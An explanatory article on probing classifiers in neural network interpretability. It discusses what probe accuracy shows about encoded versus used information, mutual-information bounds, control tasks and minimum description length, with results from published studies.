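# Probing classifiers: the difference between what a neural network's activations encode and what the network uses

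## What a probing classifier is and what its success is taken to show

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model that predicts some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The property might be the tense of a sentence, the part of speech of a word or the truth of a statement. Researchers train probes on already trained networks, mostly to find out what information the inner layers carry. High accuracy shows that the property can be predicted from those layers. Concluding that the network itself uses the property, as many readers do, requires several further steps, any one of which can fail.

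### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the input to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, or representation. An activation is a vector, so one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and measure directions and distances in that space. Training adjusts the weights in the sums. Probing starts after training, when the weights are frozen, so training the probe does not change them.

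Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintain a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes the stream after a layer as the sum of the stream before it, the output of an attention module, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron. The attention module brings in information from other tokens, and the perceptron transforms each token's vector separately. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers, and to a probe, unless a later layer cancels it.

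### The parts of a probing experiment

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes an original model f and a probe g. The original model learns to map an input x to an output y from pairs of the two. At layer l it computes the activation f_l(x), or h for short. The probe learns to map h to a property z, using a separate dataset that pairs inputs with values of z. In Belinkov's example, f labels the sentiment of a text, while g predicts parts of speech from f's activations. The researcher runs the probing inputs through the frozen network, stores the activations and then works only with pairs of h and z, without using y. The probe's accuracy therefore depends on the model, the model's training data, the type of probe and the probing data.

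The simplest probe is linear. For a property with two values it computes

p(z = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b),

where w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability. The vector w is the readout direction: the further an activation lies along it, the more probable the probe makes z = 1. For more than two classes the formula becomes softmax(Wh + b), with one row of weights per class and a softmax function that turns the scores into probabilities adding up to one.

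A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, computing softmax(W₂ s(W₁h + b₁) + b₂), where s is a nonlinear function applied to each number. Its boundaries between classes can therefore be curved or broken. For instance, it can detect that exactly one of two units is active, which no linear probe can do. However, the probe may also do more of the computation itself.

### One experiment from start to finish

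Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, devised ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. One task is to identify whether the main verb is in the present or past tense. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and labelled the tense with an automatic parser. They used 100,000 sentences to train the probe, 10,000 to choose its settings and 10,000 to test it, with equal numbers of past and present in each set. No main-verb form occurs in more than one set, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising that "walked" is past.

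Conneau and colleagues used the encoder from an English-to-French translation system to turn each sentence into a vector. They trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict tense from the training vectors, then tested it on held-out sentences. The probe predicted the correct label for 89.5 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Conneau and colleagues take success of this kind as a sign that the encoder "is storing readable tense information".

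The same paper contains results that complicate this reading. It also probes the plain average of the sentence's word vectors and an encoder of the same design with random, untrained weights.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy, one hidden layer (%) | Accuracy, linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Encoder with random weights | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| Encoder trained to translate | 89.5 | 87.8 |

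Learning to translate made almost no difference to the scores, and the random encoder scored slightly higher under the linear probe. Both encoders start from ready-made word vectors, which already carry tense. Verbs in the same sentence also tend to share a tense, and in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences the main verb's tense is the most common one. When one author checked 200 of the labels by hand, only 85 per cent were right, so the scores measure agreement with the parser as much as with English grammar.

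### How the method developed

The earliest experiments probed static word vectors, which assign each word one vector regardless of context. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, wanted a better way to compare such vectors than the usual tests of word similarity, and trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense from them in seven languages. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used logistic regression, a linear probe, to predict facts about countries and cities that were absent from the probe's training data. For yes-or-no facts about countries, it reached 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 86 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

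Some of the probe's successes had an indirect source. It predicted international calling codes well because, although the choice of digits is arbitrary, the codes follow geography. Those starting with 2, for example, belong largely to Africa. The probe did worse than the baseline on numeric ISO country codes, which run in roughly alphabetical order.

Static word vectors have no later layers that could use the information they encode. Whether anything downstream used that information hardly mattered, because it was enough that someone with the vectors could extract it. Use became a pressing question when researchers began studying the activations inside working networks.

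In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear probes to many layers of image classifiers. They compared the probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without changing the model. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error in predicting the category fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer measured. A layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, so Alain and Bengio took the falling error as a sign that the network puts information into a form that a linear probe can use more easily.

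In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues probed sentence vectors for length, word content and word order. To their surprise, a probe given only the average of a sentence's word vectors picked the correct length band out of eight 45 to 65 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 20 per cent. They traced most of this to the size of the averaged vector, which tends to be closer to zero for longer sentences because more of the word vectors' values cancel out. The vector encoded length as a by-product of averaging, not because training had put it there to serve a purpose.

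*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) drew some of the boldest early conclusions from probing. The researchers trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, to solve bracketed sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)), and asked which of two methods it had learned. One method updates a running total at every number. The other works out each bracket separately and stores the result for later. Each method produces a different series of intermediate values, and linear probes recovered the running totals far better. On long expressions, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the running totals and 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket method. The researchers concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total method. The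 comparison is some evidence for this, because the probes could have recovered the other method's values better. Still, it shows only which values can be recovered from the network's state, not whether the network uses them to compute its next state.

### "Readable", "captured" and "used"

Belinkov quotes early papers on what a good probe score means, and their wording varies. Conneau and colleagues wrote of "readable" information and of what embeddings are "capturing". A 2016 paper by Ettinger and colleagues used the term "extractability". A 2017 paper by Belinkov's group treated the score as a proxy for the "quality" of the representation. Hupkes and colleagues held that high accuracy shows the information is "indeed computed by the network". They preferred linear probes because a complex one might pick up features "not actually used by the network", which assumes that a simple probe is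 a fair guide to what the network does use.

Information is readable from an activation if some possible reader, such as a probing classifier, could extract it. To say that the network uses the information is a different claim, about what happens in the network afterwards. Belinkov objects that the terms often appear without definitions, and that early work largely assumed that the network f uses what the probe g finds.

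Researchers also interpreted probe failures loosely. Hupkes and colleagues took low accuracy to suggest that the information is absent, while Adi and colleagues more carefully added the possibility that it is "not encoded in a useful way". The standard has since become stricter. Barez and colleagues accept a successful probe as evidence that information is present and as a source of hypotheses, but not as evidence that the model uses the information, since an activation may hold "leftover" information from earlier processing. They also reject low accuracy as proof that information is absent.

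### A network of two units

A very small network is enough to separate the claims. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a hidden layer of two units that copy them, so that h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. Its output is

y = 3h₁ + 0h₂.

A linear probe with the weights (0, 1) recovers x₂ from the hidden layer without error on any data, but the network's output does not depend on x₂. When x₁ = 2, for example, the output is 6 for any value of x₂.

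A probe for x₁ also scores 100 per cent, but the output depends entirely on x₁ and not at all on x₂. More data would not reveal this difference, and neither would simpler probes, since these two are already as simple as a probe can be. Changing the zero in the output formula to a 5 would make the network use x₂, but the hidden layer would stay the same, and so would the result of any probe trained on it. A probe's accuracy depends on the part of the network before the probed layer, so it cannot show whether the part after that layer uses the information.

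The example is artificial, because someone chose its weights by hand. Only experiments can show how much information trained networks encode without using. Still, the example shows that a probe's accuracy alone doesn't prove that a network uses the information the probe finds.

### The inference in six steps

The path from a probe's score to a claim about how the network works runs through these premises:

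1. **The probe predicts z.** Its accuracy on held-out data is better than guessing. For tense, the figure was 89.5 per cent against 50.
2. **The activation therefore contains information about z.** If h and z were statistically unrelated, a probe could beat guessing on fresh data only by luck.
3. **The information is there in a form the network could read, and the probe did not supply it.** A powerful probe may work the property out for itself from raw ingredients, or memorise which words go with which labels, a danger that researchers check with control tasks built on random labels. That a linear probe did nearly as well on tense counts in favour of this premise.
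4. **The information concerns z and not a correlate.** The probe may have read the prevailing tense of the sentence instead of the tense of its main verb, just as Gupta and colleagues' probe could predict calling codes by way of geography.
5. **Later layers read it.** In the two-unit network this fails for x₂, whose outgoing weight is zero.
6. **The output depends on it.** Reading alone does not guarantee this. If two units in a further layer both copied x₂, and the output added one and subtracted the other, the network would read x₂ twice and still give the same answer for every value of it.

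Better data, stricter controls and a well-chosen probe can strengthen the first four premises. The last two concern the layers after the probed one, and pairs of h and z provide no evidence about those layers. To test these premises, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. The tense experiment did not do this. French verbs mark tense, so a system that translates into French very probably uses the tense of the English verb, but that inference rests on knowledge of French, not on the 89.5 per cent result.

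## Whether the information is there at all: mutual information and its limits

A probe that beats guessing on fresh data shows that an activation and a property are statistically related. Mutual information measures that relation in bits and does not depend on the choice of probe, so it is a natural way to define what it means for information to be "there". But it is a weak test of a network because, under a mild assumption, the activations of a trained network, those of an untrained one, and the input text all have the same mutual information with the property.

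### From a probe's loss to bits of information

Let T stand for the property and R for the activation, both of which vary from input to input. The small letters t and r stand for single values of them, the z and h of the previous section. The entropy of T is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where the sum runs over the values T can take. A property with two equally common values, such as past and present tense in a balanced dataset, has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows R. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

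I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

It is zero when the activation and the property are independent, and it equals H(T) when the activation settles the property completely.

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities p(t | r). A probe supplies approximate probabilities q(t | r). The probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over the correct labels, and training a probe usually means making this number small. Since −log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), averaging over the data gives

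H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p‖q).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy therefore can't be lower than the conditional entropy, and it follows that

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Suppose a property has 1 bit of entropy and a probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits on held-out data, for instance by giving the correct value a probability of 0.87 every time. The activations then carry at least 0.8 bits about the property. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits would give a correct but looser lower bound of 0.4 bits.

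Accuracy can also give a lower bound. In the tense experiment of Conneau and colleagues, the probe was right 89.5 per cent of the time. If it assigned a probability of 0.895 to each of its answers, its cross-entropy would be 0.48 bits, so the sentence vectors carry at least 0.52 of the 1 bit. Overconfidence can make the bound useless. A probe that is right 80 per cent of the time but assigns every answer a probability of 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 1.34 bits, which gives a lower bound of −0.34.

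These averages come from finite samples, which limits what we can prove from them. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) shows that a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for any distribution can grow no faster than the logarithm of the sample size. This limit hardly matters for tense, which carries only one bit, but it would matter for a property with an enormous number of possible values, such as the full text of a document.

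### Why activations hold as much as the sentence

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) defined probing as estimating this measure, I(T;R). Under that definition, the usual preference for small probes is a mistake. Every probe gives a lower bound on I(T;R), and the probe with the lowest held-out cross-entropy gives the tightest bound, however large it is. Researchers had worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself rather than reveal what the activations encode. Pimentel and colleagues replied that, in terms of information, there is no difference between the two.

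Their next step uses a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a variable cannot add information about any other variable. A network computes its activations R from the input sentence S, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S), where T is the property. Anyone with the sentence, a copy of the network and enough computing time could work out the activations, so they would learn nothing more about the property by being given them.

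Pimentel and colleagues get from "no more" to "exactly as much" by assuming that no two sentences produce the same activations. Some function then turns the activations back into the sentence. Applying the inequality to that function gives I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R), so the two quantities must be equal. They worked with BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on the whole sentence, but nothing in the proof is specific to BERT. They concluded that, on this definition, looking for syntax in a network's activations is "nonsensical", because the answer is known before the experiment begins.

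### Does every sentence get its own activation?

Pimentel and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that two sentences are very unlikely to get exactly the same vector, since there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later gave stronger evidence that the assumption holds for the left-to-right transformers behind most chatbots. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they proved that such a model, started from random weights and trained for any finite number of steps, gives different prompts different activations at the last token with probability one. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no pair with the same activation.

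The proof assumes smooth components and exact real numbers, but computers round numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that in a left-to-right model, the activation at a token depends only on the text up to and including that token. In "love is blind", the activation at "love" carries no information about the next two words beyond what can be predicted from "love" itself. The equality therefore holds between the activation and the text so far, not the whole sentence.

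### An encrypted copy of the sentence

The uniqueness assumption is well supported, and the data-processing inequality is a theorem, so anyone who thinks probing can teach us something about a network has to question the definition the argument starts from. An encrypted message illustrates the problem with that definition.

Suppose a layer only encrypted the sentence, always with the same key. Different sentences would give different ciphertexts, so the layer would hold exactly as much information about tense as the English text does. But without the key, neither a reader nor a probe of realistic size could identify the tense better than by guessing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encryption to show that, with unlimited computation, a message and its encrypted form are equally informative about any label, but the encrypted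 form is almost useless to a practical reader.

The example depends on the key being fixed. *Cryptographic Nature* (2015) describes the one-time pad, which uses a fresh random key as long as each message. With a one-time pad, the message and the ciphertext share no information, so even unlimited computation could not recover the message.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, training language models to predict the state of a row of 64 binary cells after 48 steps of a simple update rule. The starting state completely determines the answer, so by Shannon's measure it contains all the information needed. The models soon predicted almost perfectly under one rule, but under another, rule 30, they made no progress on a dataset of 100 million tokens. Finzi and colleagues attribute such paradoxes to the assumption that the observer has unlimited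 computing power.

Real activations are easier to decode than ciphertext, but recovering a sentence from them can still take a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues rebuilt 20-token prompts without error from one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens one at a time, runs each through the model and keeps the one that reproduces the observed activation. This requires the model's weights, whereas an ordinary probe has only the activations and some labelled examples.

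### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a meaningful number from a probing experiment, and proposed to compare the activations with a reduced version of themselves. A control function c takes an activation and throws part of it away. Theirs keep only the identity of the word and replace the activation with a fixed vector for that word, the same in every sentence. They call the difference the gain:

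G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

The gain measures how much information context adds to the word alone. It cannot be negative, because of the data-processing inequality. In practice, researchers estimate it by training a probe on each kind of vector and taking the difference between the probes' cross-entropies.

The researchers did this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best on validation data. One control used fastText, a set of ready-made word vectors learned from large amounts of text. The other used "one-hot" vectors, which merely number the words, so that the probe has to learn about each word from scratch. For part of speech, the uncertainty in bits came out as follows in four of the languages:

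| Language | Before seeing any vector | Given BERT | Given fastText | Given one-hot vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

For part of speech, BERT gave higher estimates of mutual information than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and the advantage never reached 9 per cent of the property's entropy. BERT's estimates were higher than the one-hot control's in all eleven. Pimentel and colleagues also tested dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. These labels rely more on context. BERT's estimates for them were higher than fastText's in every language, but the largest advantage, in English, was only 12 per cent of the entropy. The researchers concluded that most words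 are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes it a poor test of what context contributes.

The estimates also differ from true mutual information. The estimated gain over fastText for Turkish is −0.13 bits, but in theory the true gain cannot be negative. Leaving sampling error aside, the probe on BERT's vectors must have fallen at least 0.13 bits further short of the ideal than the probe on fastText. Subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a lower bound on the difference.

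Both controls are supposed to identify the word and nothing else, so they should leave the same uncertainty, but in English they leave 0.39 and 0.64 bits. The difference reflects how easily a probe learns from the vectors. The same effect could account for some or all of BERT's advantage over fastText. Even with perfect probes, the gain would measure the language rather than the network, because it would equal what the sentence reveals about the property beyond the word itself.

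### Two replies

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed. They rearranged the equation for cross-entropy:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q).

A probe can score well because the activations contain a lot of information about T, which makes I(T;R) large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the divergence small. This is a good reason not to rank two networks by cross-entropy alone. The lower bound still holds, because a smaller divergence only brings it closer to the mutual information, and the two are equal when the divergence is zero.

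Zhu and Rudzicz also compared control functions with control tasks, which leave the activations unchanged and replace the labels with random ones. They showed that if the randomisation is perfect, the cross-entropy errors of the two methods differ only by constant terms. The word vectors used by Pimentel and colleagues do not meet that condition, because they keep the word's identity by design.

The experimental support is also weaker than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They ranked probes from more than 10,000 settings by each method and reported that the results "highly agree". The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They respond that switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single method gives correlations just as low, but that may show only that all of these rankings are unstable.

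*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021), the other reply, came from two of the original authors. It replaces the all-knowing observer with an agent that starts with prior beliefs and learns from N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the agent's cross-entropy without the activation minus its cross-entropy with it, and it can be negative. For example, an agent might expect two fair coins to match two times out of three when they are in fact tossed independently. Seeing one coin then raises the agent's cross-entropy for the other from 1 bit to about 1.08, so the Bayesian mutual information is about −0.08 bits.

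The data-processing inequality fails for such an agent, so processing can add information. Decrypting a message helps someone who could not have decrypted it, and a network's layers may likewise help a probe that has few examples to learn from. Pimentel and Cotterell measured this by training probes on between one example and a whole annotated corpus. In English, ALBERT, a relative of BERT, made the most information available. With very little data on dependency labels, however, probes on the BERT-like models overfitted and did worse than probes given no vectors at all, while fastText already helped. On part of speech, random word vectors started far behind fastText and slowly approached it as the training data grew, as expected if both identify the word.

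This describes what probing experiments measure more accurately, but the quantity now depends on the agent's prior, the kind of probe and the number of examples, as well as on the activation. With unlimited data and a probe that can represent the true probabilities, the quantity converges to ordinary mutual information, so the original problem returns.

### What presence establishes

A positive lower bound on mutual information shows that the activation and the property are not independent. This can be useful to know when information might have been lost. The average of a sentence's word vectors is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so no probe could tell from it who did the biting. Heavy rounding can also lose information, and a left-to-right model's activation at an early token cannot contain information that only later tokens provide.

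For the full set of activations in an ordinary transformer, there is usually no such loss. Since the information is almost certainly there in some form, a failed probe is weak evidence that it is absent. A successful probe is also weak evidence that training put the information there, because the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers random weights as well as trained ones. In the tense experiment, the lower bound is 0.52 bits for the encoder trained to translate and 0.51 for the untrained encoder. If each encoder gives every sentence its own vector, both true values equal the information in the English sentence. Any advantage of the trained network must then be in how easily a limited reader can extract the information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which reviews this debate, calls information content and ease of extraction "different objects".

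## Whether the information is easy to extract: probe size, control tasks and description length

Researchers have four main ways of measuring how easily a probe can extract a property from activations. They compare the probe's performance on a trained network and an untrained one, compare its performance on real labels and random ones, count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, or measure how well the best probe in a fixed family performs. These measures can disagree about which of two layers makes the property easier to extract.

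### Untrained networks as a baseline

The simplest check is to run the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. Any accuracy the probe reaches there does not come from training the network. In the tense experiment of Conneau and colleagues, the probe was almost as accurate on the random encoder as on the trained one.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran a similar comparison on ELMo, an early language model in which two recurrent layers add context to a set of word vectors. A linear probe predicted part of speech with 96.6 per cent accuracy from the second trained layer and 96.3 per cent from an untrained one. The gap was wider when the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, with accuracies of 84.5 and 79.9 per cent.

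The size of the gap also depends on which weights are randomised. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset every weight in GPT-2 (*Probing via Prompting*, 2022), the accuracy of a linear probe for part of speech fell from 89.6 to 38.8 per cent. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can predict most parts of speech from trained word vectors, and random layers above them reduce its accuracy only slightly. The gap therefore measures what the upper layers learned if the word vectors are kept, and what the whole network learned if every weight is reset.

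### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's main proposal was the control task. To build one for part of speech, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags, matching the frequencies of the tags in real text. Every occurrence of a word got the same tag, so if "dog" was assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, it had that tag in every sentence. Such labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. It can only guess the tags of words missing from the training data.

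For grammatical dependency, they gave each word one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. In both cases, selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The part-of-speech results for ELMo's first layer were:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
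| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The larger probe's high score on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise random tags for most words could have memorised the real ones too. Low selectivity does not prove that it did. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, slightly reduced selectivity, to 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units gave much higher selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

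The larger probe's errors also suggest that it was computing part of the answer itself. It often mislabelled names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do.

Selectivity also ranked ELMo's two layers in the opposite order from accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2 per cent against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang explain that the first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use it to predict the tag.

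That explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. If that claim is right, the choice of network should not affect the control score. Li and colleagues found that in GPT-2, resetting the weights lowered a linear probe's accuracy on random tags from 48.8 to 35.8 per cent, and a nonlinear probe's from 69.6 to 45.7. The activations encode the identity of the word, which a probe needs for the control task, and training had made it easier to extract.

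They also tried a method with no separate probe, in which they put the question into GPT-2's input and trained only a set of vectors placed in front of it. On the trained network, this method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the nonlinear probe and 40.8 for the linear one. But on the random network it reached only 13.1 per cent accuracy on real tags, barely above the 12.6 per cent from always choosing the most common tag, so it seems to learn very little by itself. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes of similar design on the same activations. A difference in selectivity between layers or networks may reflect how easily a probe can recognise words.

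### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured in bits how easy information is to extract. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.014 bits for 0.99. But Bob does not have the probe, so the message must also include the bits he needs to learn it.

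In the online code, both of them train the probe as the labels arrive. Voita and Titov used the same corpus as Hewitt and Liang, with 950,028 words and 45 possible tags, and the code works as follows:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels, about 950, without a probe. Each costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, so the block costs about 5.2 kilobits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on these labels, with the same design and the same random starting weights, so they end up with identical probes.
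3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next 950 labels. If it gives every correct tag a probability of 0.5, the block costs 950 bits.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, Alice encodes a block about as large as all the previous ones together, and they repeat this until a probe trained on half the data has encoded the other half.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(yₜᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₍ᵢ₊₁₎ | the activations of that block),

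where K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and θᵢ stands for the weights of the probe trained on those tᵢ labels. The sum runs over every block after the first. A probe that predicts well after a few hundred examples makes all the later blocks cheap. One that reaches the same final accuracy only after half a million examples has already paid for its slow start.

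On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was right on 97.5 per cent of real tags and 91.9 per cent of random ones, a gap of less than six points, but the code for the random tags was about five times as long, at 515 kilobits against 96. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, at 96.3 per cent against 93.7, but their code was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so a probe with enough examples can memorise one fixed tag per word, but it cannot always tell from the word alone which real tag applies. The random tags had the longer code in all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, although accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them.

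They also tested a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and can save bits by stating them less precisely. For the first layer, the code lengths were close to the earlier ones: 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Training with this code also removes units the probe doesn't need. The probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each and kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

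Both codes depend on choices unrelated to the network. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the length of an online code depends on the learning algorithm and includes no separate penalty for the model's complexity. A different optimiser or a larger dataset would change the length. The part of the code length that comes from learning the probe can also be misleading on its own. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) reports that this part was generally smallest for networks with random weights. A probe that learns almost nothing can be described in few bits, but sending the labels then takes many.

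Description length and selectivity also give different verdicts on ELMo's two layers:

| Measure, for part of speech | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe (%) | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| Selectivity of a linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Online code for real tags (kilobits) | 96 | 115 |
| Online code for random tags (kilobits) | 515 | 717 |

Both the real tags and the random ones are easier to extract from layer 1 than from layer 2. Layer 1 is the better choice for someone who only wants to predict parts of speech. Layer 2 is more useful for studying whether the network represents grammatical categories separately from individual words, because the real tags have a larger advantage there over the random tags, which the probe has to memorise.

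### Usable information

The fourth measure names the reader in advance. Xu and colleagues start from a family V of predictors. Each predictor f assigns probabilities to the values y of a property Y, either after seeing an activation x or without seeing anything, written ∅. The uncertainty that remains for this family is that of its best member:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y),

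where "inf" is the lowest value the family can reach or approach. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing the activation:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Members of V must be able to ignore the activation, which keeps the result from being negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose two units are each on or off with equal probability, independently of each other, and a property is true when exactly one of them is on. The two units together determine the property, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. The best linear probe gives both answers a probability of 0.5, so the linearly usable information is 0. The information usable by probes with a hidden layer is 1 bit. If the next layer of the network contained a unit that was on exactly when the property was true, the linearly usable information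 would rise from 0 to 1 bit, even though no layer can add mutual information. The falling error of Alain and Bengio's linear probes reflects this kind of gain.

Usable information also has a practical advantage over mutual information, because Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error in estimating it from a sample when the family of predictors is not too complex. For linear predictors with weights of limited size, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

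However, the definition ignores how hard it is to find the best predictor, so it can give a very different result from description length. For example, a linear predictor on one-hot word vectors can assign any tag to any word, so even random tags are fully usable by the linear family. But one word's random tag doesn't help to predict another's, so an online code has to encode each new word's tag from scratch.

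### Linear or nonlinear probes

Those who prefer linear probes argue that a powerful probe's accuracy reflects too much of what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks support them. Linear probes were the most selective of those tested, and they lost almost no accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. This justification is still common. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) uses linear probes on the grounds that they are simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task, and it adds control tasks in an appendix. The control tasks are a sensible precaution because linear probes can also memorise. One on ELMo still got 71.2 per cent of random tags right.

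The case for nonlinear probes is that there is no general reason for networks to store everything linearly. Alain and Bengio argued for linear probes because a classifier's last layer is linear, so the layers before it must put the information in a form that a linear layer can use. That argument barely applies to a middle layer, because nonlinear parts of the network also use its output. Even after tuning probes for selectivity, Hewitt and Liang got 92.8 per cent on grammatical dependency from a probe with two hidden layers, compared with 91.0 from a simpler bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their activations through a matrix. They concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some information about sentence structure.

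In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trained many probes on each kind of vector, rather than choosing one size of probe, and plotted accuracy against complexity. They measured complexity by the size of the probe's weights, the number of directions it reads, or how well it memorises shuffled labels. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Joining the Pareto optimal probes gives a curve for each kind of vector, and the area under the curve, called the hypervolume, summarises the trade-off.

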